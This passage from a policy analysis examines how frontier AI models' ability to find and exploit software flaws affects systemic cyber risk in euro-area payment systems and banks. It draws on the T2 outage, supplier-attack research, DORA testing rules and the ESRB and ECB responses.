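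The Eurosystem also oversees many systems that it doesn't run. It sets standards for payment systems and card schemes and checks that they comply, and it shares supervision of clearing houses and depositories with other authorities. Card schemes are the clearest case of a choke point in Escrivá's original sense. The ECB reports in *The Eurosystem's comprehensive payments strategy* that companies from outside Europe set the rules for more than two-thirds of euro-area card transactions, and that 13 euro-area countries depend on international schemes or mobile services for payments in shops. Cash is the obvious substitute, but it accounted for only 24% of day-to-day payments in 2024, and the share of companies that refuse it had tripled to 12% in three years. The card networks have no quick replacement, so the ECB sensibly suggests that people keep a second account with another provider, a second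 way to pay, or some cash.

Clearing houses and depositories are harder to judge because there are several of each, but they cannot replace one another at short notice. A depository holds the ownership records for particular securities, and a clearing house holds its members' open trades and collateral. None of these can easily move to a competitor during a crisis. About 96% of the transactions on T2S take place within a single depository, which suggests that the links between depositories get little use, though it does not prove that others could not take over.

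A bank's technology supplier may be a choke point even though the bank itself usually isn't, because customers can hold accounts elsewhere and other banks can lend. Many banks rent their core software, their connection to the payment system and their security tools from the same few companies, and changing supplier can take a long time. TARGET Services also have suppliers. TARGET2, T2's predecessor, was a public system with strong central control, but in October 2020 it was brought down by a defect in a network device that the central banks had bought from another company, as Finextra's *ECB blames third party network device for Target2 collapse* (2020) reports.

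Escrivá's test is good at finding the systems that would do most damage if they stopped, but much worse at finding the common software through which someone might stop them. Linux, for example, is not a choke point by his definition, because nobody has tight control over it. Yet a serious flaw in it could expose thousands of banks, suppliers and payment companies on the same day. An attacker needs a weakness that many organisations share, whether or not anyone owns the software.

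### When an incident becomes systemic

Most cyber incidents hurt one firm and its customers. According to the Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), attacks could set off a wider flight of money and a shortage of liquidity (cash that banks can use at once) only if they were simultaneous, severe and prolonged. They would also have to hit several banks, or a supplier that much of the sector uses, and destroy confidence in enough institutions or financial instruments to affect the whole system.

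These conditions are hard to meet. Data theft from one large bank would not meet them, nor would a brief failure at a shared supplier. The Banco de España warns against alarmism and says there is no evidence of an immediate systemic threat from models such as Mythos. But it thinks AI could make the conditions easier to meet, because faster exploitation of flaws in shared technology could produce more synchronised waves of attacks.

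A payment failure can spread without anyone being afraid, so the emphasis on confidence fits it less well than it fits a bank run, in which people move their money out of fear. Suppose a bank has €50 million in its account at the central bank, expects €100 million from each of two other banks, and must pay out €200 million that day. If one of the two cannot send its payment because its computers are down, the bank is €50 million short. It must borrow, use up other reserves or delay its own payment, and a delay passes the problem to the next bank, even if all the banks are solvent and know it.

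### An attack on a shared supplier

The best evidence on this mechanism comes from *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023), which studied a real attack in the United States. The attack lasted several days and hit a company that provided core technology to banks. When the company discovered the intruder, it took its systems offline to limit the damage. More than 50 banks and other institutions then lost their usual connection to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's counterpart to T2.

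Kotidis and Schreft had confidential records of every Fedwire payment and a list of the supplier's customers, so they could compare the affected banks with the rest. On the first and worst day, the affected banks sent 81% fewer payments than on the same day a week earlier. Because part of that fall might have had other causes, Kotidis and Schreft compared affected and unaffected banks that were paying the same recipient on the same day. From this comparison, they attribute a 33% fall in the number of payments and a 46% fall in their value to the attack. By the middle days of the attack, the fall in value had shrunk to 20%.

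The damage to the payment system as a whole was tiny. The affected banks normally sent only 0.7% of the value on Fedwire, so a 46% fall in the value they sent reduced the total by 0.32%. Using the raw first-day fall of 72% raises that figure only to about 0.5%. If the banks had found no other way to pay, the full 0.7% would have stopped, so Kotidis and Schreft credit the fallback arrangements with reducing the effect by more than half.

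Those arrangements were slow and rather primitive. Banks could enter payments on a website or telephone the Federal Reserve, usually with no more than three payments per call, and staff needed advance authorisation to do either. Normally 93% of the affected banks would have sent at least one payment that day, but only 74% did. Later in the day the banks gave priority to larger payments, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening. None of the banks had a second supplier on standby. Competing suppliers sold expensive bundles of services that did not work together, so keeping two was impractical, and no bank could switch during the attack. By Escrivá's test, the supplier was a choke point for its customers, though not for Fedwire.

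The disruption also reached banks that had never dealt with the supplier. Those that normally received a lot of money from the affected banks received less. Smaller ones borrowed from the Federal Reserve, larger ones from other lenders, and the very largest drew on their reserves. With this money and the longer opening hours, they could still make nearly all their own payments, so the disruption spread no further. In the 2025 *Journal of Finance* version of the paper, Kotidis and Schreft add that large banks coped better.

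The 0.32% figure is not a reliable guide to the usual effect of such an attack, because ten banks send 60% of all Fedwire payments, and the largest banks connect to Fedwire directly and did not use this supplier. Kotidis and Schreft also had to conceal the supplier's name, the dates, and the attack's length and nature, so outsiders can't easily check the result or judge how skilled the attackers were.

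A simulation by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found much wider effects: an attack on one of the most active banks would affect 38% of the network on average, according to the finance blogger Skinner (2020), who quotes the study. If other banks reacted to the uncertainty by hoarding cash, the payments lost could exceed two and a half times America's daily economic output. But Kotidis and Schreft point out that the contagion in such simulations depends on assumptions about how banks react, and that the simulations leave out continuity plans. An attack on a big European bank or a widely used supplier would probably have effects somewhere between those of the real attack, which hit banks that mattered little to the system, and the simulated one, in which banks had no fallback. Neither study shows where in that range the effects would fall.

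*Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) presents scenarios in which a catastrophic attack on shared suppliers causes losses up to about 60 times those of a routine incident, mostly because business stops. This helps explain why supervisors worry about suppliers, though a large loss is not a systemic crisis if the firms can absorb it.

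There is less evidence on confidence. The Banco de España cites a paper by Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas, *Cyberattacks on Small Banks and the Impact on Local Banking Markets*, which finds that attacks are associated with deposits leaving banks. The Banco de España adds that customers may move to a bank that only seems safer. This is serious for the bank that loses the deposits but less so for the system, because the money stays in the system and the banks that receive it can lend it on. The risk to the system would be greater if customers came to doubt many banks at once, but attacks on individual small banks can't show how likely that is.

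### The day T2 stopped

The euro area has also had a large failure, though no attacker caused it. T2S failed at 08:07 on 27 February 2025 and T2 at 10:15, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. Technicians first blamed the database that the systems share. The standard remedy was to switch to a backup site, but if the database was at fault, the switch would have copied the error there. Staff instead searched transactions for the error while the systems stayed down.

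At 11:30 the crisis managers opened an emergency channel for critical payments. Participants had to submit each payment by hand, and Reuters found that only a few dozen went through. The ECB did not identify the cause, a defective piece of hardware, until the afternoon. Staff began moving to the backup shortly before 16:00, finished at 17:15, and resumed settlement at about 18:00. Clearstream's *T2S* (2025), a notice the depository sent to clients that day, reported that the deadline for trades settling against cash had moved from 16:00 to 22:00.

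According to the ECB's annual report, T2 was down for around ten hours and T2S for around eight. ESMA's starting times imply the reverse, since T2S failed two hours earlier and both came back in the evening. News reports often give seven hours for T2, which is consistent with counting only until the move to the backup was complete. By any of these figures, the system was down for most of a working day.

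Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025) reports that the ECB ruled out foul play on the day of the breakdown. The ECB later traced the failure to the storage system, where a critical component and the mechanism meant to take over from it had failed at the same time. The supplier said it had never seen this happen.

More than 15,000 people in Greece, mostly elderly and poor, got their welfare payments late, and many people in Austria got their salaries or pensions late. Some brokers' clients paid interest on borrowed money that had not arrived. ESMA reported that failed trades spread to depositories outside T2S and to currencies other than the euro and the Danish krone, because firms were missing cash and securities they had expected to use there. It said nobody should have to pay the usual penalties for late settlement on 27 or 28 February.

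A failure on Friday, the last day of the month and payday for many public employees, would have affected far more people. Banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not arrived. As it was, staff worked through the night and cleared most of the backlog. Judged by the Banco de España's conditions, the outage was severe and hit everyone at once, but it was short and there was no sign of a loss of confidence.

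Markus Ferber, a member of the European Parliament, complained that critical infrastructure needs a backup that works instantly. An ECB official replied that the hardware had several backups, but they did not help for most of the day. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told Reuters that preventing every failure might cost more than tolerating a few hours' delay. He may well be right about accidents. The ECB drew up 20 corrective actions and had finished most of them by the last quarter of 2025.

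### Updates that went wrong

Smaller T2 failures have often followed changes to the system. On 9 January 2025, the new business day began at 20:08 instead of 18:45 because staff had been loading data in preparation for the Danish krone, according to Writzl's *Operational matters* (2025). T2 had two short outages in 2026, on 29 June and 6 July. The second lasted about 40 minutes. The ECB attributed both to the same software update, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026).

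On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after little more than an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took some organisations days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and some banks lost services.

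The CrowdStrike outage showed how a single supplier can cause simultaneous failures at organisations that have no other connection. It also showed that fixing the cause quickly may do little for victims whose machines no longer start. A second data centre did not help a bank if the same security software had crashed the computers there too. The outage did not lead to a run on banks and is hard to call systemic for finance, but the public knew within hours that it was an accident and that the supplier had a fix.

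Outages like these make banks hesitate to install patches automatically, and there will be more patches to install as AI models find more flaws.

### What an attacker would change

Accidents show whether staff can switch to a backup, how many payments they can process by hand, and how quickly trouble reaches other firms, but they are a poor guide to the damage a capable attacker could do. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) stress that attackers choose their target and timing. On 30 April 2025, for example, T2 settled €2.9 trillion, one and a half times the average day's total. A hardware fault would fall on such a date only by chance, but an attacker could use the calendar to choose it.

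An attacker could also target the backup. In February 2025 the operators hesitated for hours because they feared copying bad data to the second site. That fear turned out to be unfounded, but it would be justified if an intruder had altered records. The operators would then have to find the last version of the data they could trust and work out which payments since then were genuine. If a backup started instantly, before they had done this, it would spread the damage sooner.

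Restarting after an attack would also take longer. After going offline, the American supplier first had to make sure its systems were free of malicious software, and it restored service to many customers only on the last day. In February 2025 the ECB could replace a part and be fairly sure that the part had been the problem. After an attack, it would have to make sure the intruder had gone and then convince about 950 direct participants in T2.

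## What a reassessment would change

Escrivá called for a reassessment of the robustness of financial infrastructure, meaning how seldom it fails, and of cybersecurity, meaning how well it keeps attackers out. Supervisors pay at least as much attention to operational resilience, the ability to keep or restore service after a failure or an attack. A system can have one of these qualities and lack another.

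In 2023, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) hit the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. Elderson (2026), in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, recalls that the attack disrupted the settlement of trades in US government bonds, and that the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations. The bank's cybersecurity had failed, but it was resilient enough to settle what it owed. In February 2025, the Eurosystem's T2 payment system had a failure of resilience without a breach of security, and stopped for most of a working day.

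The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, tells them to assume that disruptions will occur. Planning for resilience therefore starts from the assumption that robustness and cybersecurity have failed. The three aims can conflict. A bank that cuts off its network at the first sign of an intruder protects its data but stops serving its customers. Anyone who reassesses a payment system has to decide how much risk of an outage to accept in return for better protection against intruders. Escrivá did not address this trade-off in his sentence.

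### The Banco de España's answer

On 14 May, five days after the speech, Escrivá's staff at the Banco de España published an analysis of AI and cybersecurity in the bank's Financial Stability Report. They wrote that advances in AI and other technologies could call for "at least a partial reassessment" of existing cybersecurity strategies. This is the fullest statement of the bank's view at the time.

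The analysis describes existing rules and supervision as "conceptually sound" and as already containing the main controls that banks need. But their designers made different assumptions about how fast attackers work, how much they can automate, and how many targets they can attack at once. Monthly patching, for example, is tolerable if attackers need weeks to turn a published patch into an exploit, but not if they need hours. A small bank might reasonably expect never to meet a highly skilled attacker when such people are rare, but not if software supplies the skill. A recovery plan that assumes one broken system is of limited use if several break at the same time.

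The Banco de España concluded that authorities should update assumptions, scenarios and practices, but did not need to create entirely new regimes. It advised banks to test new software more thoroughly before using it, repair flaws faster, monitor their networks more closely, and divide their systems into segments so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the rest. It also wanted banks to be able to decide faster when information is poor.

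The bank saw no evidence of an immediate systemic threat, but it expected the tools to spread and thought time to prepare was limited. It put AI's effects on security one to three years away, and those of quantum computers further off and much less certain.

One of its reasons for caution was already out of date. According to the analysis, the available information about Mythos was limited to Anthropic's own announcements, but AISI had by then published its own tests. The mistake does not weaken the argument much because, as the bank pointed out, even if Mythos were no better than its rivals, it would be another step in the steady improvement of attackers' tools.

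The bank also described how cyberattacks could weaken banks gradually, without causing a crisis. If severe attacks became common, banks would have to spend more on security, and some would pay more to borrow because investors trusted them less. Companies that suffered attacks might struggle to repay their loans. Lower profits would leave banks less able to absorb other shocks, such as a recession.

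Updating assumptions about attackers requires knowing what the models can do, and the bank complained that developers are telling the public less. It cited an index by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT in which developers met an average of 41% of the transparency criteria, down 17 points from 2024. The bank also wanted firms outside the United States to get access to Project Glasswing or something similar.

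### What the law already requires

The rules that the bank called sound are mainly in the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, payment companies, insurers, clearing houses, securities depositories, trading venues and many other financial firms. A firm's board is ultimately responsible for technology risk. It must approve the plans, set the budget and know enough to understand them.

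Firms have to list their hardware and software, work out which parts depend on which, and identify the suppliers behind their critical services. At least once a year they must review the attack scenarios they plan for, assess their outdated systems and test their recovery plans. All but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks and a switch to backup systems in those tests. Firms must also be able to cut or divide their network connections instantly to stop problems from spreading. When they recover from an incident, they must check that their data are still correct. Doubts about this kept T2's operators from switching sites in February 2025.

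DORA requires firms to have documented policies for patches but sets no deadline in days for applying them. Firms must also ensure that all changes to their systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". A patch is a change, so a bank can't lawfully skip this process even when the patch is urgent. But DORA doesn't specify how long a test must last or require a person to carry it out, which leaves room for automated testing.

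The official summary, EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, adds that firms must report major incidents to their supervisor and manage the risks from their suppliers. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs) directly oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical. The ESAs can inspect these suppliers, even outside the EU, and issue recommendations.

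DORA also requires all but the smallest firms to monitor new technology continuously and consider what it means for their security, so those firms already had a legal duty to do much of what Escrivá called for. He was asking for more if "our" infrastructure means the systems that central banks run, because DORA does not cover central banks or payment systems such as T2. The Eurosystem sets its own standards for these.

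### A test that the defenders don't know about

DORA's most demanding requirement is threat-led penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break into a firm's live systems using the methods of real criminals or hostile states. An ordinary penetration test checks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system, while a threat-led test also checks whether staff notice an intruder and how they respond.

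*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration tests. They normally include systemically important banks, clearing houses and depositories, as well as the largest trading venues, insurers and payment companies. An authority can excuse a firm if its risks or importance do not justify a test. Otherwise the firm must be tested at least every three years.

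A small control team inside the firm manages the test and keeps it secret from the people who defend the systems, because they would be more alert if they knew. The firm chooses which critical services to include, and its board approves the choice. An outside company then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the firm and how. The control team's leader selects at least three of the scenarios that company proposes. At most one may be based on a possible future threat, which can be fictional.

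The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers have to reach agreed targets called flags, such as a particular database, and may deceive staff as well as exploit software. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", perhaps a password or access to an internal network, so that they can still test the rest of the defences. A real attacker might eventually have got that far. The control team can suspend the exercise if it endangers critical services, because attacks on live systems can crash them or damage data.

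Afterwards the defenders learn what happened. Within ten weeks, they and the testers review the attack step by step. The firm later has eight weeks to submit a plan listing the cause of each weakness, the proposed repair and the person responsible for it.

The models improve while all this is happening. If each stage after the choice of scenarios takes no longer than the periods above, the repair plan is due after roughly 30 weeks, plus the time the authority needs for approvals. At the pace AISI estimated in February, models' hacking ability would nearly triple in those 30 weeks. The next compulsory test might be almost three years away. A forward-looking scenario helps with this only if whoever writes it predicts the models' progress well.

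The Banco de España's main worry about these tests was whether the testing companies could imitate attackers who have a model like Mythos. The Commission's rules set how many years of experience and how many references testers need, but do not cover access to AI models. In May, few European testers could have used Mythos, though access has widened since.

A harder limitation is that most tests examine one firm, while the systemic danger comes from attacks on many at once. The rules allow firms that share a supplier to hold a joint exercise, called a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must include the supplier's systems. A pooled test would be much more informative than 50 separate ones for the kind of attack that cut more than 50 American banks off from their usual connection to Fedwire.

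### Too many patches

AI's most immediate effect on a bank's technology department may be extra work. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) describes how a bank that receives too many critical patches at once must either stay exposed or test less and risk outages.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank can properly test and install 40 critical patches a month. If 30 arrive each month, it can handle them all. If AI models find so many flaws that 120 arrive, the bank can either test each patch properly and fall behind, or test less and install them all. Suppose too that a well-tested patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage and a hastily tested one has a 2% chance.

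| Each month | Patches arriving | Installed | Added to the backlog | Expected outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| More patches, full testing | 120 | 40 | 80 | 0.2 |
| More patches, less testing | 120 | 120 | 0 | 2.4 |

With less testing, the bank goes from about one outage every seven months to more than one every two weeks. Outages increase sixteenfold because the bank installs four times as many patches and each is four times as likely to cause an outage. With full testing, outages barely increase, but after six months the bank has 480 critical patches waiting, which is a year's work.

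Which policy is worse depends on how likely attackers are to use the flaws that remain open. Cutting the testing causes 2.2 more outages a month. If a successful attack does as much harm as 50 outages, then with 80 flaws open, the two policies are equally harmful when each flaw has about a 1 in 1,800 chance per month of leading to a successful attack. With 480 open, that break-even chance drops to about 1 in 11,000. Refusing to lower testing standards may therefore be the better policy in the first month but not by the sixth, because the risk from the backlog keeps growing while the extra outages stay at 2.2 a month.

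Some flaws are more dangerous than others, but the calculation gives them all equal weight. In *Evolving opportunities and risks in artificial intelligence and its adoption* (2026), the CSSF, Luxembourg's financial supervisor, calls patching everything faster "unrealistic". It tells firms to start with flaws in internet-facing systems and flaws attackers are already using, even if others have a higher official severity rating. If only 35 of the 120 patches belong to these groups, the invented bank can test all 35 properly and have room for five more.

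This is probably the best available answer, but it depends on knowing which flaws attackers will use. The CSSF admits that lists of exploited flaws may lag behind what AI finds, and that a newly discovered flaw isn't on any list. It therefore wants firms to give more weight to exposure and to prepare for flaws that have no patch. Staff might switch off the affected function, isolate the system or restrict access to it, and the firm should decide beforehand who has authority to order this.

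In *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), the ESAs trust automation more. They suggest that firms look into automatic patching for high-risk systems, with automated tests and a way to undo a bad patch. This would raise the invented bank's capacity above 40, and it would avoid the dilemma if the automated tests are good enough.

The ESAs would eventually extend automatic patching to backup systems. This makes sense because an unpatched backup is an easy target. But a faulty patch that reaches the main system and the backup on the same day can disable both, much as the CrowdStrike update crashed computers regardless of their location. Patching the backup later keeps one working copy but leaves the backup exposed for longer. The ESAs mention patch timing as something to control, but do not say how long a firm should wait.

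### Do some rules now add risk?

Banks and authorities agree that attackers have become faster and that the rules were written with slower attackers in mind. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, makes the second point in its May position paper, *Frontier AI* (2026), in nearly the same terms as the Banco de España. But the Banco de España concludes that firms should change what they do within the rules, while AFME wants authorities to relax some of them. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, the ECB's July letter to bank chief executives, Buch (2026) sides with the Banco de España and calls DORA's requirements "highly relevant and valid".

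The sharpest disagreement is over disclosure. AFME wants firms to be able to patch a flaw before they tell anyone, including a regulator. A list of a bank's unpatched flaws is useful to a thief, and supervisors who collect such lists from many banks become attractive targets themselves. AFME also objects to duties to notify customers under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. It expects attackers to exploit flaws more often, frequently without stopping a service or stealing data, and thinks a stream of notices would frighten the public for little benefit. It warns that unless the rules are adapted, they risk "converting transparency obligations into attack surface".

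The argument is persuasive about technical details and the general public, but weaker about regulators. If three banks find intruders using the same flaw and each keeps quiet until it has finished patching, nobody sees that the attacks are connected, and a fourth bank gets no warning. Elderson calls the timely exchange of information about flaws and incidents a cornerstone of collective resilience. A bank could perhaps tell its supervisor at once which product is affected and withhold the details that would help an attacker. AFME goes some way towards this by asking supervisors to request only aggregate information, but aggregates that don't identify the product would not help the fourth bank.

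The two sides partly agree on downtime. AFME says that banks may have to take services offline more often to install patches, and wants supervisors to allow it. Under DORA, each firm's board sets its own tolerance for disruption, so a bank can accept more planned downtime without a change in the law. It does need its supervisor not to penalise it for doing so, and Buch accepts that boards may have to revisit their risk tolerances. AFME wanted supervisors to communicate any leniency privately, because a public announcement might undermine confidence. That would spare banks some bad publicity, but customers have a fair interest in knowing that their bank plans to be offline more often.

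AFME also asked the ECB to postpone inspections and threat-led tests because they take up the specialists who should be repairing flaws. It repeated the request in a letter to the ECB on 26 May. The ESAs, by contrast, warn that yearly penetration tests may no longer be enough and encourage firms to test more often. A short delay seems reasonable for a bank that already has a long list of known weaknesses, since it gains little from tests that find more. A general delay would leave supervisors relying on banks' own accounts of their defences just when those accounts had become less reliable.

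Many banks have not yet done what supervisors already ask, so it is hard to say whether the rules would be sufficient if banks applied them faster. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. The CSSF says that many firms in Luxembourg scan for flaws too rarely and often fix them too late. A deficiency is not necessarily a breach of DORA, but these findings suggest that practice is a bigger problem than the text of the rules. AFME could reply that when nine in ten banks fall short, supervisors may be asking for more than the available specialists can deliver.

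Banks that patched faster would also still depend on their suppliers, since they cannot install a patch that the software's maker has not written. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that by early December authorities were facing calls to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

### Elderson's case for keeping services running

Elderson, a member of the ECB's Executive Board and vice-chair of its Supervisory Board, told investors and bankers in Zurich on 3 June that a bank can have plenty of capital and cash and still be unable to operate. Supervisors spent the years after the 2008 financial crisis making sure banks could absorb losses. Capital does not restart a payment system, so banks must also show they can maintain critical services under severe stress.

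He thinks banks already have defences to build on. No cyberattack has yet threatened the survival of a major bank, which he credits to years of investment and supervision. In 2024 the ECB ran a cyber stress test on 109 banks and examined 28 of them more closely to see how they would recover from a severe incident. By June 2026 the banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the resulting findings. That is decent progress, but more than a quarter were still open after about two years.

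Elderson attributed banks' good record partly to their defences, which had raised what he called the "price of admission" and led many attackers to target less well-prepared sectors instead. He expects AI to lower it, possibly by orders of magnitude. If so, the past record is a poor guide, because it depended partly on attackers having easier targets and too little time for the hard ones. An attacker who can run many copies of a model can go after both at the same time.

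Escrivá went further than the published tests when he said the models may be effective even against defences experts once considered state of the art. He cited no evidence for this, and AISI's tests had left the question open. His practical advice does not depend on the claim, because a bank benefits from being able to restore its services quickly whether a failure is caused by a model, a human intruder or a faulty storage unit.

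Small banks may not be able to afford this, because much of the cost of security is fixed. A team that watches the network day and night costs about the same whether the bank has ten million customers or fifty thousand. If such a team cost €2 million a year (another invented figure), it would take 0.1% of the income of a bank that earns €2 billion and 10% of the income of one that earns €20 million. Elderson conceded that small and medium-sized banks may find it harder to fund adequate defences, but called this "no reason for inaction".

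DORA allows firms to apply its rules in proportion to their size and risks, and small banks normally don't have to do threat-led testing. Elderson was open to simpler rules for more small banks, provided that prudent risk management did not suffer. But the threat from automated attacks is not necessarily smaller for a small bank, which may run the same software as a large one, with the same flaws, and have fewer people to fix them.

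He offered small banks advice on good practice, which is not binding and does not pay for staff. The obvious way for them to save money is to share a security supplier. This can give a small bank far better protection than it could afford alone, but it also creates the kind of dependence that hurt the American banks when their common supplier went offline. That outage had little effect on Fedwire as a whole because those banks were small. If large banks use the same supplier too, a weakness there also puts them at risk.

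## What euro-area authorities did next

The ECB's banking supervisors were looking into Mythos more than three weeks before Escrivá spoke. On 15 April a source told Reuters that they were gathering information about the model to ask banks how prepared they were, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). They planned to put these questions to bank staff through their regular contacts. In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had already called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting the week before.

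Other central bankers had called for a rethink before Escrivá. Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told Reuters on 15 April that the US central bank needed to "revisit how we're thinking about cybersecurity". Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said the same week that central banks and regulators had to understand the new model quickly. Euro-area authorities would very probably have taken their next steps even without Escrivá's speech at Roda de Bará.

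### From regular contacts to a letter

On Tuesday 12 May, ECB supervisors held an online roundtable with AFME, the association of large banks. Escrivá had spoken only the Saturday before, so they had almost certainly arranged it before his speech. AFME later thanked the supervisors for offering to consider short-term relief from supervisory work so that banks could concentrate on urgent repairs.

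The next day the ECB published an interview in which Elderson urged banks to prepare quickly for attacks that use Mythos or similar tools. Reuters' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reported his remark that euro-area banks had no access to the model at the time, which he said made it "even more critical that banks step up and act now". Large American banks with early access were meanwhile rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found in their systems (Insurance Journal, 2026). European banks had no such findings to start from, though they could work on the weaknesses they already knew about.

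The ECB brought banks together on 26 May. Before the meeting, Elderson told the *Financial Times* that the problems supervisors had raised with banks for years were all still valid but "need to be dealt with faster", according to Bloomberg Law's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026). This was close to the Banco de España's view that the rules were sound but were designed for slower attackers.

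A month later, Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, described the meeting in a reply to Fabio De Masi, a member of the European Parliament. The ECB had used it to raise awareness, share good practices and discuss what banks should focus on. Supervisors were also encouraging banks to test themselves against a scenario of AI-driven attacks. The scenario came from the EU Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework, through which financial authorities share information and coordinate during major cross-border incidents.

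When De Masi asked about risks to financial stability, Buch told him that authorities had so far decided against using macroprudential tools because they did not think these were the most adequate response to cyber risk. Such tools are meant to protect the financial system as a whole, for example by making banks hold more capital. Extra capital would help a bank pay for the damage from an attack but would not prevent one. The ECB was therefore relying mainly on guidance, tests and pressure on individual banks.

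Elderson announced on 3 June that the ECB would write to banks, and Lagarde repeated this on 17 June. According to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026), she also said that 109 banks had undergone stress tests for AI-powered attacks. The same number of banks took part in the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, which simulated a severe cyber incident long before Anthropic announced Mythos. If the figure comes from that test, it is evidence that supervisors took cyber risk seriously early on, but not that the banks had been tested against the new models.

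National supervisors also issued warnings. Germany's BaFin repeatedly told banks that tools such as Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Microsoft's MDASH could threaten individual institutions and possibly the whole financial system, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*.

### Why the ESRB called the risk systemic

The General Board of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), on which Escrivá sits, adopted a formal warning on 25 June. The ESRB published the text on 7 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), and the ECB sent its letter to banks the same day. The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) is dated 12 days before the letter but mentions the deadline set in it, so the two institutions, both of which Lagarde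 chairs, evidently coordinated.

The ESRB's main argument is that AI models reduce the time available to fix software flaws. When a security researcher finds a flaw, the software's maker usually gets 90 days to patch it before the researcher makes it public. This works reasonably well if such discoveries are rare and no attacker finds the same flaw in the meantime. The ESRB expects models to find many more flaws, and says they can write an exploit in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks.

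Banks used those days and weeks to test patches and schedule the changes without interrupting critical services. The ESRB calls the loss of this time a "collapse of defensive time buffers". This loss is a serious problem for a single bank, but if it affects many at once because they use the same software or supplier, the ESRB fears a permanent rise in systemic cyber risk and says no fully effective remedy for that risk exists at present.

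It accepts that the same models will help defenders find flaws, connect warning signs and make repairs. But it expects these benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years, while attackers gain sooner. Banks have to keep their services running, follow rules and wait for suppliers, whereas criminals have much less to lose if they break something by accident.

The ESRB also argues that the models affect three inequalities in finance, one of which is between jurisdictions. The leading AI companies are concentrated outside the EU, which leaves the EU dependent on foreign suppliers and exposed to geopolitical pressure. If only some countries' banks can use the best models, banks elsewhere know less about their own weaknesses and compete at a disadvantage. The ESRB has the same concern within the EU, because giving access only to certain member states or types of institution would fragment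 the single market.

Attackers have an advantage over defenders in cost as well as speed. Models can take over the most technical and laborious parts of an attack, so attackers need fewer skilled people. Defenders cannot cut their costs as easily because they still have to check that each change is safe.

The gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced institutions comes from the fixed costs of security and a shortage of specialists. The ESRB warns that the weakest institution could affect the stability of the whole system. This is plausible if that institution is connected to something important or shares a supplier with many others. It is less plausible for banks that handle little of the system's money, like those in the attack Kotidis and Schreft studied.

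Parts of the warning go further than the public evidence. The ESRB says the models can carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems", whereas AISI had shown this only on simulated networks with no active defenders. The ESRB's members may have seen confidential evidence, but the warning doesn't present any. The warning's argument about time is stronger, because an exploit that takes an hour to write instead of a week leaves a bank less time to patch, even if a person has to run the rest of the attack.

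The ESRB called the models a "paradigm shift" and sounded more alarmed than the Banco de España had six weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible, because the ESRB warned about what could happen and did not say that an attack was imminent.

The ESRB counted the authorities' own abilities among the weak points. Supervisors have to keep their expectations and stress tests current as models change every few months, and prepare for failures that spread. The ESRB also said a bank may struggle to know where AI is running in its systems, since it is in customer services, internal processes and suppliers' products.

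The warning is general and sets no deadline for action. The ESRB promised to review developments in each quarterly risk assessment and to consider further steps if necessary.

### What banks had to do by 31 October

Buch addressed the ECB's letter to the chief executives of "significant institutions", the banks that the ECB supervises directly. These banks include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). JPMorganChase was a launch partner for Mythos in April, so the recipients included a bank whose parent company had the model as well as banks that had never had access to it.

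Each bank had to assess how the new threat affected it and submit an action plan to its ECB supervisors by 31 October. The plan had to set out concrete measures, who was responsible for them, and their resources and timetable. Buch asked only for the plan by that date, although the headline of Pape's article gave it as the deadline for fixing the gaps. She did want banks to deal "without delay" with weaknesses that supervisors had already found.

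For the short term, she asked banks to concentrate on a few areas:

- protecting systems that outsiders can reach over the internet, including software from suppliers and open-source components
- finding and patching flaws faster and in larger numbers, with enough staff to do so
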